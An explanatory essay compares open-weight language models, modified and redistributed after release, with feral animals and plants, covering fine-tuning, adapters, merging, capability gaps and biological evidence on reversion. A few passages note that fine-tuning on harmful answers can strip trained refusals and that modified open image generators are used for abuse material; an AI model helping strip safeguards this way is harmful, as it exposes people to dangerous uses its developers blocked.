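# What happens when open-weight models leave their developers' control: a comparison with feral animals and plants

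## What does it mean for a species, or a released model, to go feral?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that anyone can download and run it. Users can also retrain it, combine it with other models and share the result. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) notes that they can do so without oversight or control by the original developer. In what looks like a similar process, pigs, goats, pigeons, honeybees and even rice have escaped human keeping, and biologists call their free-living descendants feral.

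Breeders spend generations giving animals traits that suit people, such as tameness, and developers use computing time to train models to behave in ways that suit people, such as declining to help build a weapon. Both lose control over what happens next when the animals go feral or the model's weights are released. Feral animals and plants have existed for far longer than downloadable models, but their history may be a less useful guide than one would hope, because biologists have studied how species become domesticated much more closely than how they go feral. The comparison can also mislead anyone who does not know how a model is made.

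### From raw text to a downloadable file

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of a passage, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the fragment that actually comes next more probable. After trillions of these steps, the result is a base model, which continues whatever kind of text it is given, including recipes and threats. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, because its training text also contained lists of questions.

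Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and further training makes the kinds of output they rated highly more likely. Developers also train the model to refuse harmful requests at this stage. The raters can be inconsistent or wrong, and training on their ratings can reproduce those faults in the model's behaviour.

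Post-training teaches a model skills as well as how to behave. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the Chinese company's current best model as a post-trained version of an earlier one, Kimi K3. Moonshot trained it with reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas at once, and the score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Refusing a request and debugging a program are thus both products of post-training, and both are stored in the same weights.

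Publishing a model takes little more than uploading its weights. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. Its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a model hub where people publish and download models, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and includes a licence written for this one model and a few lines of code that download the model and start it.

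Developers who release a model usually don't share everything that went into making it, much as an animal may be sold without its breeding records. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition of open-source AI that requires information about training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with that information, so the narrower term "open-weight" fits them better.

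### What a recipient can do with the file

The most direct way to change a released model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. The procedure is the same whether the data is a hospital's discharge letters or a few hundred helpful answers to dangerous questions.

An adapter achieves a similar result with fewer resources. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones that shift the model's behaviour. In the usual design, the change to a large grid of weights is the product of two thin strips of numbers. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two strips of width 16 hold about 131,000, less than one percent as many. People can therefore share adapters as small files and attach them to their own copies of the model.

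A merge combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights. Averaging requires models with the same internal layout, and it tends to work best when they come from the same base model. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision so that the model fits on smaller machines. It isn't intended to change the model's behaviour, but it does lose some accuracy. Going from 16 bits per weight to four shrinks a model with 2.8 trillion weights from 5.6 terabytes to 1.4.

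Any of these operations produces a derivative, which its maker can also upload to a hub. The next person may then start from the derivative and never use the original.

Much of this is ordinary business. Amazon (2026), which released an open-weight model called Ergo on December 1, reports that its customers want to run models on their own hardware and customize them with their own data. But people who want to do harm have the same freedom. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

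### How good the open models are

This matters mainly because the models in circulation are capable. Estimates of how far they trail the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, vary a good deal between evaluators.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points on an index built for comparing models of different dates. The overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. The strongest American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until a better open model comes out, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights were released. Willison (2026), in *Introducing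 Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote at the October launch that no open-weight model had scored so high relative to the frontier before.

Other measurements put open-weight models further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, but six to seven months in cybersecurity skills. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a research agenda called the Singapore Consensus, give a range of three to twelve months, depending on the capability.

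Public tests also seem to favour the open models. Amazon reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, while the closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of training, Opus scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. On the longest tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 and no open model scored above 20.5. Amazon obviously benefits from a test where its own model, Ergo, beats the other open ones, but it gains nothing by reporting that the closed models are so far ahead. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found the same split across 17 benchmarks, with open models roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Three months is probably at the low end of the range. Even a ten-month lag would put the best open models level with the best closed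 models of early 2026, which is a great deal of capability to give to strangers.

Most of the leading open models come from China, where the main developers are Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Epoch AI also lists open releases from OpenAI and Google, which keep their strongest models closed. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. These figures cover only OpenRouter's traffic.

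### Wild, domestic and feral

In artificial selection, people decide which individuals breed, as when a shepherd breeds only the calmer rams. In natural selection, some individuals leave more surviving offspring than others under the conditions they live in, without anyone choosing them. Domestication is usually understood as what happens to a population that people keep and breed over many generations.

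*Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019), a review of feral animals and plants, uses "feral" for free-living organisms that descend mainly from domesticated ancestors. They differ from those ancestors because people no longer deliberately support their reproduction. Their ancestry distinguishes them from wild organisms. Wolves and dingoes both hunt and breed without human help, but wolves are wild and dingoes are feral because only dingoes descend from domestic dogs.

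The word "mainly" matters here. Some wolf populations carry a small share of dog ancestry, on the order of 5 to 10 percent, and they still count as wild. (Feral populations differ among themselves as well, some coming from a single domesticated lineage and others from a mixture.)

Plants and animals often go feral in farm fields and cities, not only in wilderness. People feed some feral cats and horses, but these animals still count as feral because they largely fend for themselves and no longer serve the purpose for which people bred their ancestors. Some feral populations have been domesticated again, including the ancestors of longhorn cattle. Appearance is a poor guide to whether an animal is wild or feral. Przewalski's horse was long considered the last truly wild horse, until ancient DNA suggested that it descended from horses domesticated by the Botai people of Central Asia, as Gering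 and colleagues recount.

Biologists disagree about where domestication begins and ends. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) proposes dropping human control from the definition, noting that 76 to 83 percent of all dogs live outside direct human control. Under its definition, a population is domestic if it cannot sustain itself outside human-made environments, and it goes feral only by evolving until it no longer needs them. A "feral" barn cat is therefore still domestic, since it depends on the farm, and bed bugs are probably domestic too. Horses are not, because herds can sustain themselves without people. The dingo is feral whether the test is human control or dependence on human-made environments.

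Lord and colleagues also reject a sharp line between artificial and natural selection. They cite evidence suggesting that cereal grains grew larger because seedlings competed with one another in ground that people had cultivated, not because farmers chose the best seed.

Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, also dislike definitions based on control, but find this replacement unworkable. Spengler recalls seeing cats deep in the forests of upstate New York, where they would be a rare sight now that conservation has brought back the coyotes. If domestic means unable to survive without people, then protecting coyotes makes cats more domestic, and it seems odd that the return of a predator could do that. They also defend the older practice of comparing domesticated organisms with their ancestors, trait by trait.

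For models this is more than a quarrel over words. By the standard of Lord and colleagues no model could be feral, since none persists without computers and electricity that people supply. By the standard of Gering and colleagues a modified model comes closer, because its ancestors had a developer and that developer has no hand in its further copying. But somebody does. Copies of a model exist because people, or software that people set running, made them. The nearest living parallel may therefore be less the dingo than a pedigree dog that has changed hands, whose new owner breeds it to a different standard. (Researchers dispute whether the sorting that goes on among such copies deserves the name of evolution.)

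### The comparison, pair by pair

With that reservation, the correspondences run as follows.

| In animals and plants | In open-weight models | The plainest mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Breeder | Developer | A breeder chooses among offspring that already differ. A developer changes the weights directly. |
| Bred trait | Post-trained behaviour | A bred trait can fade over generations with nobody touching it. A stored model does not age or mutate, so its behaviour stays until someone alters the weights. |
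| Wild ancestor | Base model | The wild ancestor lived without people and has often died out or changed since. A base model never lived anywhere, and the original file survives unchanged. |
| Interbreeding | Merging | Animals find their own mates. A person picks the models to merge, and may pick more than two. |
| Habitat | Model hubs and hardware | Feral animals feed and breed in their habitat. A stored model does not copy itself: someone has to download it, store it and run it. |

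The survival of the original is probably the mismatch that most weakens the comparison. When farm pigs go feral, their descendants change even if no one wants them to, and no one can go back to the founding animals to start again. The Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot uploaded on November 4 will be the same file in ten years if anyone keeps a copy, however many derivatives people have made from it. Claims about feral populations that depend on the passing of generations therefore need some other basis before they can apply to models.

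Here, a "feral" model is one that people other than the developer have modified and passed on without consulting the developer. The licence may well permit all of this. The term doesn't imply that the model escaped or has a will of its own. Unlike a feral pig, which finds its own food, a feral model is a file on a disk that does nothing until somebody runs it.

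## Do domesticated animals and plants turn back into their wild ancestors?

When feral organisms regain the traits of their wild ancestors, biologists call it reversion. The evidence since Charles Darwin's time mostly supports his doubt that reversion is universal. Many early naturalists had reported that it always happens, and Darwin took an interest in their reports. The question matters here because our comparison treats the base model as the wild ancestor. If domesticated animals revert once people stop choosing their mates, a released model might return to something like its base model once its developer has lost control.

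In their review, Gering and colleagues conclude that going feral is not domestication in reverse. They name three assumptions among biologists that have held the subject back: that formerly domesticated populations are too uniform or too new to adapt quickly, that captive breeding always makes a lineage less fit for life outside captivity, and that feral organisms predictably revert to their wild form. The evidence for all three is mixed. *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) reports that a single generation of captive breeding can sharply lower the success of fish returned to the wild. Yet feral pigs, cats and dogs thrive around the world. People released pigs on the Galápagos Islands about a century ago as a reserve of meat, and within decades the relative sizes of the pigs' brain regions had diverged from those of farm pigs.

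Feral animals often behave more like their wild ancestors than domestic animals do. Gering and colleagues cite studies in which feral roosters were more aggressive than domestic ones, and feral chickens and guppies were warier of predators. It is hard to know how much of this is inherited, because animals that grow up among predators also learn to avoid them, and nobody has systematically separated the two effects. Many studies also compare feral animals with whatever domestic breed is available rather than with the stock the feral animals came from, so the differences they find may have existed before any animal went feral.

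### Do the traits of domestication come and go together?

Complete reversion would be more plausible if the traits of domestic animals all changed together. Darwin noticed that many domesticated vertebrates differ from their wild relatives in similar ways. They are tamer, and they tend to differ in coat colour, body size, skull shape, brain structure and hormones. Biologists call this set of traits the domestication syndrome.

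The leading explanation starts with tameness. Early people presumably kept the least fearful animals, or the least fearful animals came closest to human camps. Fearfulness depends partly on the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that give rise to pigment cells, much of the face and the adrenal cells that release stress hormones. A change in how neural crest cells develop could therefore make an animal calmer and, as a side effect, give it white patches and a shorter snout.

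*Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* collects evidence that other traits change as animals become tamer. When researchers bred captive foxes for tameness alone, the foxes' bodies and physiology changed as well. When researchers selected red junglefowl, the wild form of the chicken, for tameness, the birds' growth and metabolism shifted towards those of domestic chickens. In a population of wild mice that people handled often, white patches and shorter heads appeared within ten years, although nobody had deliberately bred for either. Genome comparisons of village dogs, cats and horses also show rapid change in genes that steer neural crest cells.

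Feral animals that lose their tameness don't seem to regain their ancestral coat, face and brain more or less together, as they should if tameness brings the other domestic traits with it. There are doubts about domestication syndrome even in domestic animals.

Sherratt, Böhmer and colleagues (2025), in *From wild to domestic and in between*, tested the domestication syndrome on the skulls of 912 rabbits: 59 wild, 121 domestic and 732 feral. If the syndrome holds, domestic rabbits should have smaller braincases and shorter faces for their size. Their braincases were smaller, but their faces were longer. Earlier work had suggested that the predicted skull changes occur only in certain extreme modern breeds.

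The feral rabbits fell between the wild and domestic ones on both measures, but Sherratt and colleagues conclude that one cannot call this a reversal. The feral rabbits' skulls changed shape with size differently than wild or domestic skulls did, and some had shapes that none of the wild rabbits had. The "feral" group includes every free-living rabbit from outside Iberia and south-western France. Some of these rabbits' ancestors probably spread without ever being fully domesticated, which may explain some of the intermediate skulls.

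### Brain size in mink, pigs and dingoes

Brain size is a good trait for testing reversion because museums hold many skulls, and braincase volume is a fair guide to brain volume. Domesticated mammals usually have smaller brains for their body size than their wild relatives, and feral populations usually keep the smaller brains. Some biologists have seen this as a case of Dollo's law, the idea that a trait lost in evolution does not come back.

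The American mink looks like an exception. Breeders have raised it for fur since the 1920s, and escaped mink had established themselves in Poland by the end of the 1970s. Pohle, Zalewski and colleagues (2023), in *Domestication effect of reduced brain size is reverted when mink become feral*, compared the skulls of 35 wild North American mink, 54 mink from Polish fur farms and 203 feral mink from Poland. They filled each braincase with small steel beads, calculated its volume from the beads' weight, and divided that volume by the cube of the skull's length to correct for body size.

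By this measure, male farm mink had braincases 23 percent smaller than those of wild males, and females had braincases 29 percent smaller than those of wild females. After a little more than 40 generations in the wild, feral mink had regained most of the difference, and their braincases were only 7 to 8 percent smaller than those of wild mink.

Pohle and colleagues point out that this recovery came from a change in body size. Feral males had skulls about 7 percent shorter than farm males, but their braincases had almost the same volume. Because the correction uses the cube of skull length, this difference alone raises relative braincase size by more than a fifth. Feral females had slightly smaller braincases than farm females. Fur breeders had made mink bigger, and feral mink lost some of that bulk while roughly keeping their braincase size. They have largely regained the ancestral proportion,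 but they are still larger than wild mink, and their braincases are 13 to 14 percent larger in absolute terms.

Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in pigs. For *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, they used CT scans to measure the brain cavities of 92 adult wild boar, domestic pigs and feral pigs. The 18 feral pigs came from northern Australia, where pigs have lived for up to two centuries in a large and demanding environment. The feral pigs' brains were 14 percent smaller than those of wild boar, although the researchers had expected larger brains.

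Cucchi and colleagues also propose that these pigs' brains shrank again after their ancestors went feral, because a small brain needs less energy and Australian pigs often die of hunger and drought, but the data don't really establish this. The difference between feral and domestic pigs was not statistically significant, so the feral pigs may have kept the brain size of their domestic ancestors. The domestic skulls also all came from European breeds, while some of the pigs that settlers brought to northern Australia came from China and Timor. Even the difference in brain size between wild boar and domestic pigs is less certain than textbooks once suggested. Older studies put it at up to 40 percent, but this study found 18 percent, which was also not significant in pairwise comparisons.

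Researchers in the same study also tested whether captivity itself shrinks the brain. They caught wild boar piglets at six months and raised 22 of them to 25 months, 12 in an enclosure of 3,000 square metres and 10 in a stall of 100 square metres. Repeated scans showed that their brain cavities grew by a third over that time, at the same pace in both groups. Their adult brains were, if anything, slightly larger than those of boar that hunters had shot in the wild, perhaps because the captive boar ate better. So living in a pen, at least from six months on, does not reduce a boar's brain to the size of a pig's. Pigs' smaller brains are probably inherited, so a feral piglet would not develop a larger one merely by growing up outdoors.

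Feral sheep on Mediterranean islands still have small brains after thousands of years without breeders, so time alone is evidently not enough to restore brain size. Feral pigs in Sardinia have regained larger brains, with more densely packed neurons in the parts that handle smell. But Pohle and colleagues note that these pigs do not produce some of the proteins behind the wild boar's keen sense of smell.

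The dingo is harder to interpret. In *Brain size/body weight in the dingo (Canis dingo)*, Smith, Lucas and colleagues (2018) found that the brains of 128 free-ranging dingoes, relative to body weight, were within the range of domestic dogs but larger than those of most breeds, and similar to those of coyotes. *The Australasian dingo archetype* adds a brain scan of one dingo, whose brain was 20 percent larger than that of a domestic dog of similar size.

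This would count as recovery only if the dingo's ancestors had the small brains of modern dogs, and they may not have. Ballard and Wilson (2019), in *The Australian dingo*, argue that nobody has shown that the dingo was ever domesticated. Its ancestors may have been merely tame, like working elephants, which live with people but have not been bred into a separate population. On that view the dingo is not feral, and its brain had less to recover from. Ballard and Wilson suggest testing dingoes for the extra copies of a starch-digesting gene that a domesticated ancestor should have passed on. The oldest securely dated dingo remains are more than 3,000 years old, far older than most modern dog breeds, so comparing dingoes with today's dogs can't show whether the dingo's brain recovered.

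### Why mixed ancestry matters

A trait can return only if some animals or plants in the population carry genes for it or acquire them. Breeders often keep the individuals with the form of a trait they want, so gene variants (alleles) for other forms become rare or vanish. Whether a feral population can regain these variants depends a good deal on its ancestry.

Biologists call a feral population endoferal if it descends from a single domesticated lineage, such as one breed or one crop variety. An exoferal population descends from a mixture, either of several domesticated lineages or of domesticated and wild ones. Among 23 crops that have produced weedy or invasive forms, Gering and colleagues report, the two kinds of origin are about equally common. The mixing may happen before the organisms arrive in a new place, soon after, or centuries later, as when European chickens reached Pacific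 islands where Polynesian settlers had long before introduced junglefowl. (Merging is the nearest counterpart among models.)

Interbreeding can be harmful. Wild fish that breed with farmed ones often have less successful offspring, because the mixing breaks up combinations of genes that worked well together. But interbreeding can also introduce traits that a domestic stock lacks. European honeybees in the Americas, for example, began defending their hives much more fiercely after interbreeding with African bees.

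#### How weedy rice got its seed shedding back

Wild rice drops its seeds when they ripen, which is called shattering. This helps a wild plant spread its seed, but a farmer wants the grain to stay on the stalk until harvest. Early farmers therefore ended up with rice that holds on to its seeds, largely because of a changed version of a gene called *sh4*. Weedy rice, a feral form that infests rice fields, sheds its seeds again.

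Gering and colleagues describe two ways in which weedy rice regained the ability to shed its seeds. In Southeast Asia, it acquired the wild version of the gene *sh4*, at least partly by interbreeding with wild rice. In the United States, evolution did not simply run backwards, because weedy rice still carries the domestic version of *sh4* and sheds its seeds due to changes elsewhere in the genome. These changes are in different places in the two main American groups, which suggests that each group regained the trait independently.

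The American plants have regained a wild trait without its original genetic cause. In the field, the rice seems to have reverted, but it still carries the domestic version of *sh4*. Similarly, studies of feral chickens and sheep found that the parts of the genome that seem to have changed since the animals went feral overlap only slightly with those that changed during domestication.

#### Why rabbits overran Australia in 1859 and not before

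The best-documented case of mixed ancestry is the European rabbit in Australia. Five domestic rabbits arrived in Sydney with the first British settlers in 1788. Over the next seventy years, people brought in rabbits more than 90 times and reportedly released them in at least 30 percent of cases. Accounts from the time describe tame animals with floppy ears and fancy coats. Some formed local colonies, but none spread far.

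In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Victoria who wanted rabbits to hunt, asked relatives in England to send some. By one family account, they could find only six young wild rabbits, so they added seven grey ones that villagers kept in hutches. Twenty-four rabbits reached Melbourne on Christmas Day, so the original thirteen had probably bred on the ship. Within six years Austin reported killing 20,000 on his estate. Rabbits then spread at about 100 kilometres a year, the fastest rate recorded for an introduced mammal.

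In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) tested whether this release caused the invasion. Farmers had also opened up pasture and killed predators, which might have made the country easier for any rabbit to invade. In that case, many of the old colonies should have expanded at around the same time. If instead Austin's rabbits were special, most Australian rabbits should descend from them alone.

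The researchers sequenced the protein-coding genes of 187 rabbits from Australia, New Zealand, Britain, France and eight domestic breeds. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to one closely related group found across the continent. Genetic diversity within the group fell with distance from Austin's estate, as expected if small numbers of rabbits kept founding new colonies at the edge of their range. The group had both wild and domestic ancestry, and its closest British relatives were in south-west England, where Austin's family lived. Four rabbits from Sydney were mainly of domestic descent and seem to descend from earlier introductions.

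This is strong evidence that one release produced the invasion. The evidence that wild genes made the difference is weaker, because the study did not identify which genes helped and only one mainland release succeeded. A rabbit from Cattai, near Sydney, had even more wild British ancestry than Austin's, yet its relatives had not spread. Alves and colleagues suggest that they may have arrived after Austin's rabbits had taken the surrounding land. Still, rabbits in Tasmania and New Zealand also did not spread for decades, then multiplied in the 1860s, around the time that rabbits with wild ancestry arrived, which makes it less likely that the link between wild ancestry and spread is a coincidence.

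Tasmania also shows how easily a nineteenth-century naturalist could have mistaken interbreeding for reversion. In 1869 its surveyor general, James Calder, remarked that as the rabbits multiplied, their coats had changed to the grey of wild English rabbits. The two Tasmanian rabbits in the study had both domestic and mainland Australian ancestry, so at least some of the grey probably came from mainland rabbits.

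Feral rabbits normally have mixed ancestry. *Selection against domestication alleles in introduced rabbit populations* (2024) covers 297 genomes from three continents, and Uppsala University's *How the domestic rabbit became a marauding invader* (2024) reports that all six feral populations in the study had both wild and domestic ancestors. The researchers had expected to find domestic rabbits that had readapted to the wild.

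In these populations, gene variants that had become common under domestication tended to become rarer again, though some declined more than others. Albino and all-black rabbits are common in hutches but practically absent from the feral populations, presumably because predators spot them easily. The variant that dilutes coat colour has little effect on camouflage and remains fairly common. Variants linked to tameness also declined. Selection mostly acted on different parts of the genome in different populations, but the parts they shared often involved genes active in the brain and nerves.

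The rabbit results also count against the idea that tameness holds domestic traits together as a single package. Feral rabbits have lost variants for tameness but kept some of the domestic coat colours, so at least those two traits can change independently.

### Bred traits that succeed in the wild

The domestic variants discussed so far are at best harmless outside captivity, but others may be beneficial. Many North American wolves have black coats because of a gene variant that came from interbreeding with domestic dogs. The variant spread across the continent, which Gering and colleagues take as a sign that it may help wolves survive.

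*Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* describes another example, an immune-system gene that Alpine ibex, a wild mountain goat, acquired from domestic goats. The gene seems to have spread because it was useful, and it made the ibex's immune genes more varied. Some of the colours that pigeon fanciers bred may also have helped feral pigeons, and domestic genes may let wild boar near farms produce larger litters. Breeders select for fast growth and many offspring, which are often advantages in the wild too, particularly when a population is new and has room to expand.

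The same gene variant can both help and harm an animal. In the Soay sheep that have long lived feral on Scottish islands, a domestic variant gives rams smaller horns. Rams with small horns win fewer mates but live longer. Rams with one copy of this variant and one of the other do well at both mating and surviving, so neither variant disappears.

Crossing can also produce traits that neither parent had. California wild radish descends from crosses between the cultivated radish and a weedy wild species. Most of its traits are intermediate or resemble the crop's, but its fruits are heavier than those of either parent and protect the seeds better from finches. When researchers grew all three side by side at several sites in California, the hybrid left more offspring than its parents. It has displaced both of them in the state.

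Some effects of farming persist without any obvious benefit or harm. Feral chickens, many generations out of captivity, still carry gut bacteria with some resistance to the antibiotics that farmers use.

### Which traits return, which persist and which are new

These cases suggest that feral populations keep or lose each bred trait separately. A bred trait tends to disappear if it is harmful in the new habitat and the population has some way to replace it. That may be a gene from a wild relative, as in Asian weedy rice, a change in a different gene, as in the American weeds, or simply a smaller body. A bred trait tends to persist if it does little harm, if it is useful, or if the population lacks the variation to evolve an alternative. New traits appear where mixing produces new combinations or where the population faces conditions that its ancestor never did.

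The habitat matters because feral populations rarely return to where their wild ancestors lived. *Going Wild in the City*, a review of feral animals and plants in cities, points out that the new habitat may be very similar to the old one or completely different, and that even in a similar habitat, selection acts on an animal that domestication has changed. The review rejects an earlier suggestion that Hawaii's feral quail could count as wild again because they had lost their domestic habits. Their domesticated ancestors had probably lost genetic variation, and a return to wild habits would not restore it.

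Applied to models, the rule suggests that whether a trained behaviour lasts depends on whether it hinders the people who now modify and choose among the copies, and whether they can easily replace it. A refusal that gets in a user's way could therefore be less likely to last than an ability to write good code. The rule gives no reason to expect a modified model to drift back to its base model as a whole.

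The rule's main weakness is that biologists often learn how much of a disadvantage a trait is in the wild only by seeing what happened to it. They explain the small brains of Australia's feral pigs by hunger and drought, but could have explained larger brains by the demands of the landscape. The rule is most useful when the disadvantage can be predicted. Anyone could have guessed that a white rabbit in open country would not last long, and that a rice plant that keeps its seeds on the stalk would do badly without a farmer to sow them. Nobody can yet make that kind of prediction about brain size with much confidence.

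## How fast are bred traits lost once breeding stops?

A feral population can lose a bred trait within one animal's lifetime or keep it for tens of thousands of generations. The speed depends on how the loss happens. An animal that grows up without people may develop differently even though its genes are the same. Natural selection may remove a trait that leaves its bearers with fewer offspring. Mutations may slowly break a trait that no longer affects survival or reproduction. Wild relatives may also interbreed with the population and introduce their own gene variants. Several of these often happen together, which makes it hard to tell afterwards how much each contributed.

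Biologists call it relaxed selection when the selection that maintained a trait weakens or ends. The usual example is eyesight in a dark cave. In *Relaxed selection in the wild*, Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009) point out that biologists can usually predict how a trait will respond to a strong new pressure, but not to the removal of an old one, because the outcome depends on whatever else still affects the trait. A breeder's choice of mates is one such pressure. When it ends, a white coat no longer improves a rabbit's chances of being bred, but it still makes the rabbit visible to hawks. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* calls it reversed selection when a previously favoured trait becomes a disadvantage, and predicts that this removes traits more readily than relaxed selection does.

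### Changes within a single lifetime

Many traits depend on how an animal grows up as well as on its genes, which biologists call plasticity. Moose that grow up where wolves have died out are less watchful, even if they meet predators as adults. But according to Lahti and colleagues, mothers that lose calves to returning wolves quickly become watchful. Much of a farm animal's calm may likewise come from daily handling, so its first offspring born outdoors could seem much wilder without any genetic change.

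Plasticity can also weaken selection on a trait. The cave molly, a fish that lives in complete darkness, has evolved smaller eyes, yet in a lit laboratory it can see and even chooses mates by sight. An ability that an animal never uses does it little harm beyond the burden of upkeep, so selection acts on it only weakly.

The Soay sheep of St Kilda, a group of Scottish islands, show how much plasticity can mislead an observer. Breeders predict the change in a trait such as weight by multiplying the difference between the chosen parents and the flock's average by the share of that difference that their offspring inherit. If the parents are 1 kilogram heavier than average and the inherited share is 0.3, the next generation should be 0.3 kilograms heavier. Larger Soay sheep tend to do better and weight is partly inherited, so the sheep should have become larger over the generations. Scientific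 American's *Higher temperatures may be shrinking Scottish sheep* reports that they instead shrank by 5 percent over 24 years.

*The dynamics of phenotypic change and the shrinking sheep* (2009) separated the causes of the change in the sheep's average weight. Ecological conditions contributed most, and selection explained little. Someone with only the weights might have mistaken the change for evolution.

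### How selection removes a costly trait

Suppose a share *p* of the copies of a gene in a population are the domestic variant, and each leaves 1 − *s* times as many copies in the next generation as a copy of the wild variant does. After one generation, the ratio of domestic to wild copies is *p*(1 − *s*) to 1 − *p*. The odds of the domestic variant, *p*/(1 − *p*), are therefore multiplied by 1 − *s* each generation, so after *t* generations they equal the original odds times (1 − *s*)^*t*.

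For a variant to fall from 99 percent to 1 percent, its odds must fall from 99:1 to 1:99, a factor of 9,801. If the variant halves the number of descendants (*s* = 0.5), this takes about 13 generations. It takes 87 generations at *s* = 0.1 and 914 at *s* = 0.01. For an animal with one generation a year, the range is therefore about 13 to 914 years.

The decline is also uneven. At *s* = 0.1, the fall from 99 to 90 percent takes 23 generations, while the fall from 90 to 10 percent takes only 42. A bred trait may therefore look stable for a long time and then seem to collapse, even though the pressure on it has been constant.

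The formula assumes that every copy of the variant is equally harmful, but many coat-colour variants are recessive, meaning that they show only in animals with two copies. Animals with one copy look normal and pass the variant on, so it can persist after the trait has almost disappeared. In the extreme case, every albino rabbit dies before breeding. If *q* is the albino variant's share, 1/*q* then rises by one each generation. If the variant starts at 50 percent, 1/*q* goes from 2 to 162 over 160 generations, so the share falls to about 0.6 percent. Only one rabbit in 26,000 is then born albino, but about one in 80 still carries the variant.

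#### Where the cost comes from

Lahti and colleagues distinguish drawbacks that a trait has everywhere from drawbacks that arise only in certain surroundings. Some mosquitoes resist insecticide because they make an altered version of an enzyme that the insecticide normally disables. The altered enzyme also works less well in the mosquito's nervous system, so resistant mosquitoes are often at a disadvantage where there is no insecticide. The drawback of a stickleback's bony armour depends on the surroundings, because growing it slows the fish down in fresh water but not in salt water. The same is true of a rabbit's white coat, which does no harm in a hutch.

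The disadvantage of carrying a trait can also change over time. In one New England population of potato beetles, one of the disadvantages of insecticide resistance shrank between 1999 and 2005, apparently because other genes had changed to compensate. An old bred trait may likewise be less of a disadvantage than a recent one, because the animals have had longer to adjust to it. Lahti and colleagues also warn that biologists have seldom measured these disadvantages well enough to test predictions about how fast traits are lost in natural populations. Without a value for *s*, the formula gives only a range of possibilities.

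#### When every animal carries the variant

If every member of the population carries the domestic variant, selection cannot reduce the variant's share, whatever the value of *s*. Selection changes that share only when carriers leave more or fewer descendants than non-carriers, and here there are no non-carriers. The population may shrink or die out, but the variant's share stays at 100 percent until an alternative appears.

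A mutation can supply a missing wild form of a gene, but the wait may be long. A population of 500 animals has 1,000 copies of a gene. If one copy in 100,000 mutates back to a working wild form each generation, this happens about once in 100 generations. Most new variants, even helpful ones, then disappear by chance while they are still rare. Roughly one in five variants with a 10 percent advantage survives this stage, so the population would wait about 500 generations on average for one that lasts. The real wait could be much longer, because a gene can break in many ways and usually only a few changes repair it. A change in a different gene can sometimes have the same effect sooner, as it did in American weedy rice.

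### Traits that no longer matter

When a trait neither helps nor harms, only mutation and chance wear it down. If mutation breaks one working copy of a gene in 100,000 each generation, the share that still works after *t* generations is 0.99999^*t*. Half the copies still work after about 69,000 generations. (Stored models do not decay in this way.)

On average, this happens no faster in a small population than in a large one. With *N* copies of a gene, the number of newly broken copies per generation is *N* times the mutation rate. Each broken copy, if harmless, has a 1 in *N* chance of eventually replacing all the others. The *N*s cancel, so harmless mutations take over at the mutation rate, a result Lanfear (2014) describes as surprisingly robust.

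A trait that needs many genes is lost faster. If it depends on 100 genes and the failure of any one of them ruins it, half the intact sets of those genes are lost after about 690 generations. Even so, few populations have been feral for that long, and most domestic species have existed for only a few thousand years.

Field measurements of such decay are rare. One study of trembling aspen, a tree that spreads by sending up new stems from its roots, counted viable pollen in clones of different ages. Sexual fitness seemed to fall by between 0.01 and 0.1 percent a year. At that rate, it would take centuries or millennia to halve. A study of wild radish over nine generations found no significant fall in the average.

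Ground squirrels around Lake Tahoe in California have lived without predatory snakes for an estimated 70,000 years. They have lost nearly all their resistance to rattlesnake venom, but they still recognise a rattlesnake and throw sand at it. Arctic ground squirrels, after an estimated three million years without predatory snakes, have no resistance and don't recognise a rattlesnake. Lahti and colleagues expect behaviour to outlast physical traits when selection for both weakens, partly because the same nerves and hormones serve several behaviours. Selection for one behaviour then helps to preserve the others, though nobody has shown this directly in a natural population.

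Nobody knows how much venom resistance reduced the Tahoe squirrels' fitness, so its loss can't be attributed to mutation alone. Most studies that have looked for selection against an unused trait have found it. The effects of selection and mutation are easier to separate in insects and other arthropods that have stopped reproducing sexually. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* reports that in these species the females' sexual traits seem to have shrunk more than the males'. The females' traits probably still reduce fitness, whereas males are so rare that selection hardly acts on theirs.

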